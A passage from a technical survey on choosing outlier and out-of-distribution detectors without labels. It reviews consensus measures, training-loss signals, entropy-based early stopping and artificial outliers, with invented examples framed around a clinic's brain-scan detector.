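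Researchers borrowed two of these measures from work on neural networks that learn to describe images. UDR (unsupervised disentanglement ranking) ranks settings by how consistent the results are when a network is trained several times from different random starting points. For outlier detection, Ma and colleagues compared each candidate with others that used the same detector under different settings, and took the median similarity. They doubted the premise that consistency indicates a good candidate, because most detectors are sensitive to their settings, which is why people need model selection.

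ModelCentrality compares each candidate with every other one. If $B_{ik}$ is the similarity between the rankings that candidates $i$ and $k$ produce, and there are $N$ candidates, then

$$\mathrm{MC}_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\ne i}B_{ik},$$

and the user picks the candidate with the largest value, the one nearest the middle of the pool.

The danger is that candidates may share their mistakes. In the invented example below, three candidates rank the six scans from 1 (most normal) to 6 (most unusual). The two poor candidates could be one detector with two nearly identical settings. The similarity $B$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

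| Scan | Truth | Good candidate | Poor candidate 1 | Poor candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 brain scan A | ID | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| T1 brain scan B | ID | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| T1 brain scan C | ID | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Brain with stroke lesion | OOD | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CT scan of a brain | OOD | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| MRI scan of a heart | OOD | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **ModelCentrality** | | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

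The two poor candidates correlate at 0.94 with each other and at −0.03 and −0.09 with the good one. ModelCentrality therefore selects poor candidate 1, with a regret of 0.78.

Two other methods refine the consensus in steps. HITS, which Jon Kleinberg devised in 1999 to rank web pages, treats a candidate as trustworthy if it gives high scores to suspicious points, and a point as suspicious if trustworthy candidates give it high scores. It repeats the two calculations until the results stop changing. The pseudo-label method averages the candidates' rankings, keeps the candidates that agree with the average, averages their rankings, and ranks every candidate by its agreement with the new average. Neither method corrects the failure in the example, because the two poor candidates dominate the first average and the later steps reinforce it.

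### A test on 39 datasets

Marques and colleagues tested their stand-alone measure on only two detectors, and Goix tested another on only three candidates. Neither compared the new measure with any other. Ma and colleagues built a much larger test, with 297 candidates from eight types of detector, including 36 versions of LOF, 36 nearest-neighbour detectors and 81 isolation forests. They ran them all on 39 data tables, in which the share of outliers ranged from 0.2% to 46%, and used each measure to pick one candidate per table.

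They compared the picks with two baselines, a random candidate (the average performance of all 297) and an isolation forest with random settings (the average of the 81). A paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between two methods on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the ranks in one direction outweigh those in the other. The last column below shows how far down the list of candidates one must go on every dataset before the pick is no longer significantly worse than the candidate at that position. This column orders the methods somewhat differently from the means because it comes from paired tests.

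| Choice | Mean AP | Mean AUROC | Comparable to the …th best of 297 (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 0.342 | 0.704 | 144 |
| Xie-Beni | 0.354 | 0.690 | 127 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 0.682 | 115 |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.730 | 99 |
| UDR | 0.384 | 0.769 | 93 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.404 | 0.771 | 82 |
| HITS | 0.397 | 0.762 | 95 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.371 | 0.749 | 81 |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | 0.763 | 84 |

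The rows for UDR and ModelCentrality use a similarity that gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

No stand-alone measure did significantly better than random choice by average precision. Two of the ten clustering indices tested did significantly worse, even though Ma and colleagues gave all ten the true number of outliers, which a real user wouldn't know. IREOS did beat random choice by AUROC ($p=0.006$), presumably because it uses the inputs as well as the scores, but it took more than 16 days on the largest dataset, which has about 50,000 rows.

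All the consensus measures beat random choice, but none had a significantly higher AP than the isolation forest. ModelCentrality had a significantly higher AUROC, but by less than 0.01. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the measures would be useful in practice, because nobody would train 297 candidates to match a single detector that takes moments to train.

Comparing the internal measures with the isolation forest is slightly unfair to them, because the isolation forest had the highest mean AP of the eight detectors on these same 39 datasets. Someone with only their own unlabelled data could not have discovered that, but anyone can read it in a published benchmark, so the comparison is a fair test of whether internal measures add anything to common knowledge. The datasets also overlap. The pima dataset appears twice with the same 768 rows, and several others appear in two versions,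 so the tests rest on somewhat fewer than 39 independent cases. Removing the overlap is unlikely to make the measures look useful, because their averages are so close to the random baseline.

Isolation forest is also a weak standard because it was only about as good as the 84th best candidate. Some other detector had a higher average AP on 28 of the 39 datasets. On one dataset of recorded vowels, isolation forests averaged an AP of 0.13, while a detector based on the angles between points averaged 0.69. Choosing the detector well would therefore bring large gains, but using the internal measures to choose did not achieve them.

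*The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a journal version of the study, recast as a survey with the same numbers. It describes the baseline as isolation forest with default settings, but the baseline is still the average of the 81 forests. It also suggests a more modest role for internal measures, as inputs to a learned selector. In October 2026, *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, an audit of anomaly detection for graphs, still cited the negative result as the finding on label-free selection.

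### Signals from training

Many neural detectors also produce a training loss, which takes no extra computation to obtain. An autoencoder, for instance, is a network that compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild normal inputs, and its error in rebuilding an input serves as that input's outlier score. The autoencoder with the lowest error on held-out normal data is not necessarily the best detector.

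An autoencoder with enough capacity could simply copy its input. Its error would then be zero on both normal scans and everything else, so its AUROC would be 0.5. As with likelihood, the loss measures how well a model handles normal data, not how well it handles outliers. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) calls validation with the training loss unreliable because the models with the lowest loss are not necessarily accurate detectors.

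The same problem occurs in other fields. *AUCp* (2026), on medical images, argues that reconstruction metrics favour the best reconstruction, not the best detection of abnormalities. *Template-free search for gravitational wave events using coincident anomaly detection* (2026) reports that the training run with the lowest loss did not always perform best. It chooses among runs by estimating precision and recall from coincidences between anomalies in separate data streams. This is also a form of consensus, but it is safer if the noise in one stream is independent of the noise in the other. The clinic's candidate detectors lack that independence because they all score the same scans.

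Researchers still use validation loss because nothing better is available. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* applies it to normal graphs and does not claim that it is optimal.

If the training data already contain outliers, as the archive does, changes in the loss during training are more informative than its level. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses these changes to decide when to stop training. The method relies on "inlier priority", the tendency of a network to learn the normal points first. Normal points are more numerous, so they make up most of the total loss. They also resemble one another, so a change to the network that lowers the loss on one usually lowers it on the others. Outliers push the network's weights in scattered directions, and the network fits them only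 later. Detection is best after the network has learned the normal points and before it has learned the outliers.

To find that moment without labels, Huang and colleagues divide each point's loss $\ell_i$ by the total and compute the entropy of the result:

$$p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

Entropy is highest when all the losses are equal. Suppose three normal points and one outlier each start with a loss of 1, so $H=1.39$. Once the network has learned the normal points, the losses might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and $H$ falls to 0.79. If training continues until the outlier's loss is also 0.1, $H$ returns to 1.39. The algorithm saves the network as it was when entropy was lowest, and stops training after a set number of further steps without a clear decline.

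Huang and colleagues tested this on three tables and two sets of handwritten digits, with up to 72 settings for each of three neural detectors. Average AUROC rose in all ten combinations of dataset and detector. The autoencoder's results on the tables were typical of the larger gains:

| Dataset | Full training | Stopping by entropy | ModelCentrality | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.878 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.853 |
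| Letter | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.868 | 0.616 |
| Vowels | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.912 | 0.749 |

On the digits, the autoencoder's gain was under 0.01. Early stopping also cut its training time by 61% to 96%. ModelCentrality did slightly better on the tables, but it needed all 64 autoencoders, while the entropy figure is the average for a single autoencoder with random settings.

This result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding because it only concerns choosing between successive stages of one network. The user still has to choose the network, and the method has its own settings. Huang and colleagues varied the number of steps to wait depending on the dataset and detector, and they advise adjusting the learning rate by looking at the entropy curve.

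Huang and colleagues planted artificial outliers in 19 datasets and found that early stopping helped with outliers that formed their own cluster and with ones scattered far from the normal data. It did not help significantly with outliers on the fringe of the normal data, which the network learns at the same time as the normal points. When such outliers made up 40% of the data, average AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.900. Huang and colleagues also exclude pre-trained networks, because pre-training distorts the entropy curve. A follow-up, *EntropyStop* (2024), adds proofs for the measure. The method does not apply to a detector trained only on clean ID scans, because the training data contain no outliers for the network to learn late.

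### The pool decides what agreement is worth

In Ma and colleagues' test, consensus measures roughly matched isolation forest. Among Huang and colleagues' 64 autoencoders, ModelCentrality easily beat isolation forest on the three tables. Dai and Fan (2025), in *AUTOUAD*, got a result different from both. They trained detectors on half of the normal rows in each of 38 datasets and tested them on the other half mixed with anomalies. This setup is closer to the clinic's position before launch, when it has only ID data. Their pool contained up to 2,667 candidates.

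| Choice | Mean AUROC | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 0.893 | 0 |
| Normalised pseudo discrepancy | 0.835 | 0.058 |
| Relative top-median | 0.794 | 0.099 |
| Isolation forest, default settings | 0.781 | 0.112 |
| Expected anomaly gap | 0.765 | 0.128 |
| Excess mass / mass volume | 0.758 | 0.135 |
| Random candidate | 0.752 | 0.141 |
| HITS | 0.734 | 0.158 |
| ModelCentrality | 0.707 | 0.186 |

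Both consensus measures did worse on average than a random choice. Dai and Fan attribute this to the majority deciding the winner, so that a pool with many poor candidates produces a poor choice. The same effect may explain some of the earlier success. More than a quarter of Ma and colleagues' candidates were isolation forests, which were also the best detectors on average. Forests with different settings probably give similar rankings, which would bring the consensus close to theirs. If so, the choice of candidates did much to determine which detectors the measures selected.

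A user could reduce this effect by listing each detector equally often or by removing near-duplicates. But unrelated detectors can also miss the same kinds of outliers, for instance when they all use the same features, and the user can't detect this from the scores alone, even after pruning the list.

Dai and Fan propose three measures, two of which are purely internal. Relative top-median takes the average of the highest 5% of scores on the training data, subtracts the median and divides by the median, so it ranks candidates higher when they give a few points much higher scores than the rest. The expected anomaly gap resembles a clustering index averaged over several possible splits. Neither was significantly better than random choice ($p=0.13$ and $0.57$), which supports the earlier negative finding in a different setting.

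The third, normalised pseudo discrepancy (NPD), did much better, with a significant lead over every other rule they tried. It compares scores on held-out normal data, $s_{\text{val}}$, with scores on generated data, $s_{\text{gen}}$:

$$\mathrm{NPD}=\frac{\big(\overline{s_{\text{gen}}}-\overline{s_{\text{val}}}\big)^2}{2\big(\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{gen}})+\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{val}})\big)+\epsilon},$$

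where bars denote means and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The generated rows come from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the real data in each column, but with no relation between columns. In a table of patients' heights and weights, the generated data would include people 190 cm tall who weigh 50 kg. NPD favours detectors that notice such broken relationships.

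NPD uses artificial outliers, so it is only partly internal, and Dai and Fan call it "semi-internal". When they used it to tune one detector at a time, its benefit varied by detector. It raised the mean AUROC of a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, from 0.747 for random settings to 0.840. For Deep SVDD, a related neural-network method, it made no difference (0.745 and 0.744). If the columns of the real data are already independent and normally distributed, the generated data match them and NPD is zero for every candidate. All 38 datasets consisted of numerical features, so the result may not extend to detectors for raw brain scans.

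### Combining several weak measures

Combining several measures might provide enough information even if each provides only a little. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, on sequences such as blood pressure readings. They ranked the candidates using three kinds of measure: prediction error, centrality among the candidates, and performance on anomalies injected into the data. They then combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives first place among $N$ candidates $N-1$ points, second place $N-2$, and so on.

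They support the method with a theorem. If $M$ measures are independent and each is more likely than not to rank the better of any two candidates first, the probability that the Borda count ranks a given pair in the wrong order is at most $2e^{-M\epsilon^2/2}$ for some fixed $\epsilon$. This bound shrinks slowly as $M$ grows. With $\epsilon=0.5$, 30 measures are needed to bring it below 5%.

These conditions are hard to meet. Ma and colleagues' results give little reason to think that a typical stand-alone measure is better than chance, and measures that use the same scores are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Even measures that are right more often than not can produce the wrong combined ranking, because the Borda count adds up places. Suppose there are nine candidates, and each measure has a 60% chance of ranking them correctly and a 40% chance of dropping the best one to last place.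 The best candidate then has an average place of 4.2 and the second best has 1.6, so adding more measures makes the Borda count more likely to choose the second best.

Goswami and colleagues try to remove bad measures before producing the final combined ranking. They calculate how much each measure's ranking changes the combined one, and discard the group that changes it most. This assumes that most of the measures are good, so the problem of the two poor candidates now applies to the measures instead.

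In tests on more than 275 series, they report that their method was as effective as choosing with labels for part of the data. This result is more encouraging than Ma and colleagues' result, but the task was narrower, with five detectors and one to four settings for each, so at most 20 candidates. Their method also used injected anomalies, so it did not rely only on the detectors' own scores on the original data.

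Idan (2024), in *Towards Unsupervised Validation of Anomaly-Detection Models*, also uses agreement among detectors, but first selects a panel to compare the other candidates against. The method looks for five detectors that agree on which points are strong outliers and disagree about the order of ordinary normal points. The reasoning is that there is a right answer about which points are strong outliers, while the order of normal points is largely arbitrary, so disagreement there suggests that the detectors work in different ways. Idan then scores every other candidate by its distance from the panel's combined ranking, with more weight on points that rank as anomalous and on points where the panel is nearly unanimous.

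Across nine datasets, the rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true performance was between 0.84 and 0.96. An IREOS-type measure reached 0.61 to 0.88, and excess mass and mass volume reached 0.32 to 0.60. The IREOS figures are surprisingly high compared with Ma and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different candidate pools, datasets and tests. Selection depends only on the top pick, and a measure can get a high correlation by separating terrible candidates from decent ones while still failing to identify the best.

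Idan's study does not overturn the negative finding either. It used a pool of about 25 candidates and compared the panel's own predictions with those of the average candidate and other ensembles, not with those of a plain isolation forest. Some design choices depended on labelled results. Idan changed the definition of an ordinary normal point after the first version gave unsatisfactory results on datasets made by merging classes, and chose the ranges of several settings because they worked best in the experiments. The method also needs an estimate of the share of outliers, which the clinic does not have for its archive.

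## Can artificial outliers stand in for real ones?

A clinic with only normal scans could make artificial outliers by corrupting some of them, score the corrupted and untouched scans with every candidate detector, and keep the detector with the highest AUROC. This requires no manual labelling, but the labels' usefulness depends on how well the clinic guesses what real outliers look like.

That guess can be quite wrong and still work, because the candidates only need to rank in the same order on artificial outliers as on real ones. The artificial outliers need not look like real ones or be equally hard to detect. If the clinic will use only one candidate, only the top of the ranking matters. The invented example below compares two sets of artificial outliers. AUROC is in percent here and in the rest of this section.

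| Candidate | Real outliers | Artificial set 1 | Artificial set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 97 | 90 |
| B | 94 | 96 | 76 |
| C | 93 | 95 | 78 |
| D | 70 | 99 | 80 |
| E | 65 | 80 | 82 |
| F | 60 | 75 | 84 |
| G | 55 | 70 | 86 |
| H | 50 | 60 | 88 |
| **Rank correlation with real outliers** | | 0.86 | −0.33 |
| **Regret** | | 25 | 0 |

Ranking the candidates on Set 1 gives nearly the right order but puts D first, and D does worse on real outliers than the average candidate. Ranking them on Set 2 puts the best candidate, A, first but reverses the order of the rest.

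A simple condition limits the regret. Let $A(c)$ be candidate $c$'s AUROC on real outliers and $\tilde A(c)$ its AUROC on artificial ones. Suppose that for some constant $b$ the difference $\tilde A(c)-A(c)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $b$ for every candidate. If $c^*$ is the best candidate and $\hat c$ the selected one, then

$$A(c^*)\le\tilde A(c^*)-b+\epsilon\le\tilde A(\hat c)-b+\epsilon\le A(\hat c)+2\epsilon,$$

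so the regret is at most $2\epsilon$. Artificial outliers may be far too easy, provided they are about equally too easy for every candidate. Set 1 fails because it flatters D by 29 points and A by only 2. The clinic cannot check the condition without real outliers, and by the two-region argument no construction meets it for every kind of outlier.

Artificial outliers could also stand in for real ones if they resembled them closely enough. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, tried to derive a guarantee from this resemblance, using real anomalies to measure how far their artificial ones differed from them. In every case they computed, the bound allowed differences in error of more than 0.5, which is too loose to guarantee any ranking of detectors. The evidence for artificial outliers is therefore experimental.

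### Ways of making them

Gaussian noise is the simplest construction. It draws every pixel independently from a bell curve, and the user chooses only the spread.

Adversarial perturbation starts from a normal image $x$ with label $y$ and changes every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss $L$:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

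With a small $\epsilon$ a person sees no difference, but the classifier may change its answer.

Held-out classes are real images. The user retrains the classifier without, say, dogs, and then treats photographs of dogs as outliers.

CutPaste copies a random patch of a normal image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. On a brain scan, it might put a piece of skull in the white matter.

Fung and colleagues' own method for making artificial outliers mixes two normal images using a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They run both images backwards through the model to get internal representations $h_1$ and $h_2$, then regenerate the first image, replacing $h_1$ with $0.3h_1+0.7h_2$. The results have realistic textures and backgrounds but distorted content, such as a bird with the wrong shape. The model needs no further training, even for images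 unlike those it was trained on.

Many artificial outliers are too easy to detect to help choose a detector. For comparison, Fung and colleagues used unrelated everyday photographs as outliers. Most candidates scored an AUROC of almost 100, and their ranking had practically no correlation with the ranking on real outliers. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance From Embedding-Space Geometry?*, found the same problem with machine recordings, which a pretrained network converts to vectors. Candidates perfectly separated random Gaussian vectors from normal recordings in at least 96% of cases, which left many tied at an AUROC of 100 with no basis for choosing between them.

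### Holding out known classes

Tuning on whatever real outliers are available is a risky alternative. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different OOD collections from a standard benchmark. The false positive rates varied so much with the tuning collection that the detectors' ranking changed.

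Their alternative uses only the classifier's own training data. They remove $M$ randomly chosen classes and retrain the classifier on the rest. Images from the removed classes are now outliers for the retrained network, and probably difficult ones, because they come from the same collection as the training images. They repeat this for $N$ random choices of classes and draw $S$ samples of retained images $I_{ij}$ and removed images $O_{ij}$ for each retrained network $f_i$. They then search for the detector settings $\phi$ with the highest average score:

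$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\mathrm{AUROC}(\phi;\,f_i,I_{ij},O_{ij}).$$

Averaging makes the result depend less on which classes were removed. Finally, the detector is attached to the original classifier, which has learned every class. This assumes that settings suited to the retrained networks also suit the original, which becomes less plausible as $M$ grows.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 other classes, as the outliers. Each column shows results for detectors tuned on a different kind of artificial outlier. ReAct caps large activations in a late layer of the network, while VRA and PLF reshape the activations with more flexible functions.

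| Detector | Settings to tune | Noise | Adversarial | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 85.80 | 85.51 | 86.42 |
| ASH | 1 | 74.19 | 77.03 | 76.77 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 89.55 | 89.55 | 89.60 |
| VRA | 3 | 71.82 | 85.68 | 86.22 |
| PLF | 7 | 82.47 | 84.70 | 85.55 |

For VRA, held-out classes beat noise by 14 points but beat adversarial images by only half a point, which is within the variation between runs. With ImageNet as the ID data and a ResNet-50 classifier, PLF did best with held-out classes on three of five OOD collections and with noise on the other two. This contradicts the claim in the accompanying text that held-out classes were best on all five. With a second classifier, held-out classes were best on four of the five.

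Results were mixed for the detectors with one parameter. Tuning on held-out classes worked best for nearest neighbours on all six OOD collections with CIFAR-10, but by at most 0.07 points. It was never best for ASH in 15 comparisons on ImageNet and its 200-class subset. The value of a single parameter can still matter a great deal. With the ResNet-50 and wildlife photographs as outliers, nearest neighbours scored 63.79 after tuning on noise, 86.37 after tuning on adversarial images and 85.99 after tuning on held-out classes.

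Mondal and colleagues also compared tuning on held-out classes with tuning on the real OOD data that the benchmark supplies. They call the results generally comparable, which overstates the similarity for some detectors. When held-out classes replaced the real OOD data, PLF's AUROC on ImageNet rose from 76.82 to 78.08 on near (hard) outliers but fell from 95.27 to 91.90 on far (easy) ones. Across all five detectors on ImageNet and its subset, the change lowered performance on far outliers in all ten comparisons and raised it on near outliers in eight.

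This is to be expected if held-out classes resemble near outliers. It counts against Mondal and colleagues' hypothesis that a detector tuned on hard cases will also handle easy ones. However, the benchmark's tuning images for ImageNet come from the same collection as one of the three far test sets, which gives detectors tuned on them an advantage on that set.

Another weakness is how $M$, the number of removed classes, is chosen. The chosen value is the one with the highest AUROC on fresh samples of removed and retained images, and the noise level and the size of the adversarial perturbation are chosen in the same way. But each value creates a different test, so this rule tends to select the value that makes the artificial outliers easiest to detect. For ASH and PLF on ImageNet-200, it selected ten classes, although removing thirty would have raised the average AUROC on real outliers by about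 0.9 points. The rule may also have put the noise and adversarial baselines at a disadvantage.

Mondal and colleagues retrained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 and 80 for CIFAR-100 to try all their values of $M$. They say each experiment takes roughly 30 minutes on a workstation and warn that the method could require a prohibitive amount of computation for language models. The clinic could not use the method because its classifier has only two labels, and removing one leaves nothing to classify.

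Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid retraining. They take a normal image, delete the logit of its true class, and treat the remaining logits as the output for an unknown class. They use these outputs to tune one setting of their own detector, which measures how sharply the classifier's energy curves around an image's features. Averaged over four in-distribution datasets, the detector scored 86.24 when tuned this way and 87.20 with fixed values of the setting. Tuning did not lower the score on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100.

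The shortcut of deleting a logit works only for scores that depend on logits. It leaves the features unchanged, so a nearest-neighbour detector would give the image the same score before and after, whatever the value of $k$.

### Editing normal images

Fung and colleagues tested selection directly on 329 tasks. Each of 200 bird species and 102 flower species was the normal class in one task. The other 27 tasks used photographs of industrial products with real defects, from the MVTec-AD and VisA collections. The ten candidates were all nearest-neighbour detectors with $k=3$ and differed only in the pretrained network that supplied the features. For each task, Fung and colleagues altered some normal images, mixed them with unaltered ones, and picked the candidate with the highest AUROC on the mixture.

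The table shows how often each rule found the best candidate, followed by its regret in points. The real outliers are the single hardest type for each task, such as the other bird that is easiest to confuse.

| Selection rule | Birds (200 tasks) | Flowers (102) | MVTec-AD (15) | VisA (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest network | 11; 17.3 | 43; 3.4 | 4; 6.9 | 1; 11.6 |
| Unrelated photographs | 30; 15.2 | 50; 2.4 | 4; 6.9 | 1; 11.6 |
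| Diffusion mixing | 66; 8.9 | 59; 2.3 | 4; 11.5 | 0; 10.9 |
| CutPaste | 60; 8.3 | 37; 4.5 | 2; 10.7 | 1; 7.8 |

Choosing a detector with either kind of altered image halved the regret of always using the largest network on the bird data, but increased it on MVTec-AD. On both MVTec-AD and VisA, the altered images identified the best candidate about as often as a random pick from ten would. CutPaste had lower regret than diffusion mixing on the bird data, even though it found the best candidate less often, so its wrong choices must have had lower regret on average.

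With all other species together as the outliers, diffusion mixing found the best candidate for 109 of the 200 birds. When Fung and colleagues averaged each candidate's AUROC over all the bird tasks, the rankings from artificial and real outliers disagreed on only 3 of the 45 pairs of candidates. A clinic has one task, so the relevant figure is the success rate for individual species, which was just over half.

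Fung and colleagues' explanation is that mixed images resemble differences between species, while CutPaste images resemble small local damage. Real industrial defects overlap with normal images in the networks' features, so the defects are hard to detect and the candidate detectors are hard to rank.

*Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity* (Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on MVTec-AD with more realistic defects. A language model looks up how a given object typically gets damaged and writes editing instructions at four levels of severity, which an image editor applies to photographs of intact objects. The editor also slightly changes the rest of the picture, and a detector could do well by picking up those traces instead of the damage. To prevent this, the method compares the features of the original and edited pictures and copies only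 the damaged region back into the original.

The candidates were variants of one detector, trained on between one and eight images per product. The baseline was the candidate with the best average performance over all products, chosen using the real defects. No real user could choose it that way, so the comparison was demanding.

| Selection rule | Mean regret | Regret on the worst product |
|---|---|---|
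| Best single candidate for all products | 2.9 | 10.5 |
| Artificial defects, mildest level | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Second level | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Third level | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Most severe level | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| All levels together | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Mild artificial defects are the most useful for choosing between detectors, because every reasonable detector catches the severe ones. Pröll and colleagues conclude that barely detectable defects provide most of the information, though using all four severity levels together worked almost as well. This suggests that the clinic should simulate faint lesions rather than scans with half the brain missing. Mondal and colleagues' rule for setting the noise level, however, favours easy outliers.

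More realistic artificial defects also led to better selection. In a smaller pool of candidates, the best single candidate had a regret of 3.8 points. Selecting with cruder, hand-designed edits reduced regret to 2.7, and selecting with realistic defects reduced it to 1.0. A different generator of realistic defects reached 1.1, so the benefit did not depend on one particular editor. Selection did not help locate defects within an image, probably because the artificial defects were larger and more compact than real ones.

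Pröll and colleagues then applied the method to a hydropower turbine for which no images of defects exist, so they could not measure regret. They instead tested whether the detectors were picking up traces of the image editing. The detectors separated edited images without defects from real photographs with an AUROC of only 58.3, so they were mostly responding to the added damage.

### Tests on machine sounds

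Wilkinghoff and Tan ran one of the largest comparisons, with 208 candidates and 174 tasks. Each task provides about 1,000 normal recordings of one type of machine, and the detector must find recordings of faults. Each candidate pairs one of four pretrained audio networks with one of 52 ways of summarising a recording as a single vector. All of them score a recording by its distance to the nearest normal recording.

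They use the logarithm of that distance as the score, and rank candidates by a lower bound on AUROC. Let $\Delta$ be the score of a random outlier minus the score of a random normal recording, and suppose its mean $\mu$ is positive. As a fraction, AUROC is the probability that $\Delta>0$. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean, then gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}\ge\frac{\mu^2}{\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{out}})+\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{in}})+\mu^2}.$$

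Only the variance for normal recordings, $\mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{in}})$, is observable, so artificial outliers have to supply the other two quantities. The bound ranks candidates in the same order as Dai and Fan's NPD, except when a candidate scores artificial outliers lower on average than normal recordings. NPD squares the difference, which would raise such a candidate's rank, whereas Wilkinghoff and Tan set the bound to zero.

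The bound also helps when artificial outliers are too easy to detect, because it keeps rising after AUROC has reached 100. With random Gaussian vectors as outliers, choosing by AUROC gave a regret of 7.89 points, about the same as choosing at random (7.93). Choosing by the bound gave a regret of 5.36.

The next table shows regret in points on the 90 tasks that Wilkinghoff and Tan reserved for evaluation. Fixed selection picks the candidate that did best on labelled faults from other machines and uses it for every new machine. Inlier variance needs no outliers and picks the candidate whose scores on normal recordings vary least. The other rules use the bound. The last column divides each distance by the typical spacing of the normal recordings nearby.

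| Selection rule | Plain distance | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 7.99 | 8.01 |
| Fixed selection | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| Inlier variance | 5.30 | 5.19 |
| Dai and Fan's Gaussian outliers | 4.73 | 4.95 |
| Shuffled features | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| Spliced recordings | 9.03 | 7.41 |
| Real recordings under other operating conditions | 3.29 | 3.75 |

Inlier variance was clearly better than chance, so normal data contained useful information about these faults. It was also clearly worse than fixed selection, partly because the four networks' scores differ in spread. A shuffled feature vector takes each entry from a different normal recording. Wilkinghoff and Tan recommend shuffled features as the default because they need no extra labels, but they beat fixed selection only with the normalised distance.

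Real recordings from other operating conditions did best with the plain distance. Using them requires a record of the conditions each one was made under. The clinic's nearest equivalent would be real scans taken with other settings, if it has any on file.

Choosing with outliers spliced together from different recordings was worse than choosing at random when the plain distance was used. With the normalised distance, the spliced recordings scored as no more unusual, on average, than the real ones in about 30% of the results. Artificial outliers can therefore be too similar to normal data, as well as too easy to detect. Regret in this study depended heavily on how the artificial outliers were made, and Wilkinghoff and Tan needed labelled faults to find out which methods worked. A clinic choosing between CutPaste and held-out scans would likewise need labelled outliers to know which works better,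 unless it has an unlabelled deployment sample to match them to.

Fixed selection does not always perform so well. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (Mkrtchian, 2026) used the same series of benchmarks to compare 45 candidates that differed mainly in how they calibrated their scores. In the 2025 edition, performance on the labelled machines had a rank correlation of 0.06 with performance on new ones. The best calibration probably varies more between machines than the best audio network does.

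Mkrtchian's own criterion uses only normal recordings and ranks candidates higher when their scores are similarly distributed under two recording conditions. It reached a correlation of 0.91 in 2025, but a fixed default did at least as well in the 2023 and 2024 editions. Some candidates met the criterion but detected very little, so Mkrtchian uses the labelled machines to exclude the worst tenth of candidates.

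The most favourable result comes from sound recorded in car interiors. Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*, trained 28 autoencoders with different numbers of layers and filters on fault-free recordings. They made artificial faults by adding a narrow band of extra sound to the spectrogram, a picture of loudness at each frequency and motor speed. The band lay at one frequency, at one speed, or along a line where frequency rises with speed.

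| Selection rule | AUROC, all faults |
|---|---|
| Lowest reconstruction error on healthy recordings | 53 |
| Average of the 28 autoencoders | 74 |
| Artificial faults | 88 |
| Labelled faults | 88 |

Reconstruction error selected the network with the fewest layers and the most filters, probably because that network came closest to copying its input. The artificial faults selected the same network as the labelled faults. With half or twice as much training data, the network they selected scored within one point of the best one.

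However, the faults in the test were also simulated. Kunte and colleagues produced them by adding or changing bands in a model of the car's sound, and sound-quality experts judged the results realistic. The artificial faults used for selection also consist of added bands, so they were bound to resemble the test faults. The study shows that the method works if engineers know roughly how a fault will alter the spectrogram, but it doesn't test whether they know this.

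The variety of the outliers may matter more than whether they are real. Kunte and colleagues also selected networks using one type of real test fault and measured them on the others. With 200 training recordings, selecting on rotational imbalance alone gave an AUROC of 75 on wind noise, while selecting on the artificial faults, which covered three patterns, gave 100.

### Detectors that have seen the test

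Artificial outliers are also commonly used to train detectors. CutPaste began as a way to train a network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. If one candidate was trained on CutPaste edits and the clinic validates with CutPaste, that candidate's AUROC mostly measures how well it learned its training task, while the other candidates were not trained on such edits. Candidate D in the invented example shows the pattern this would produce, scoring 99 on artificial outliers and 70 on real ones.

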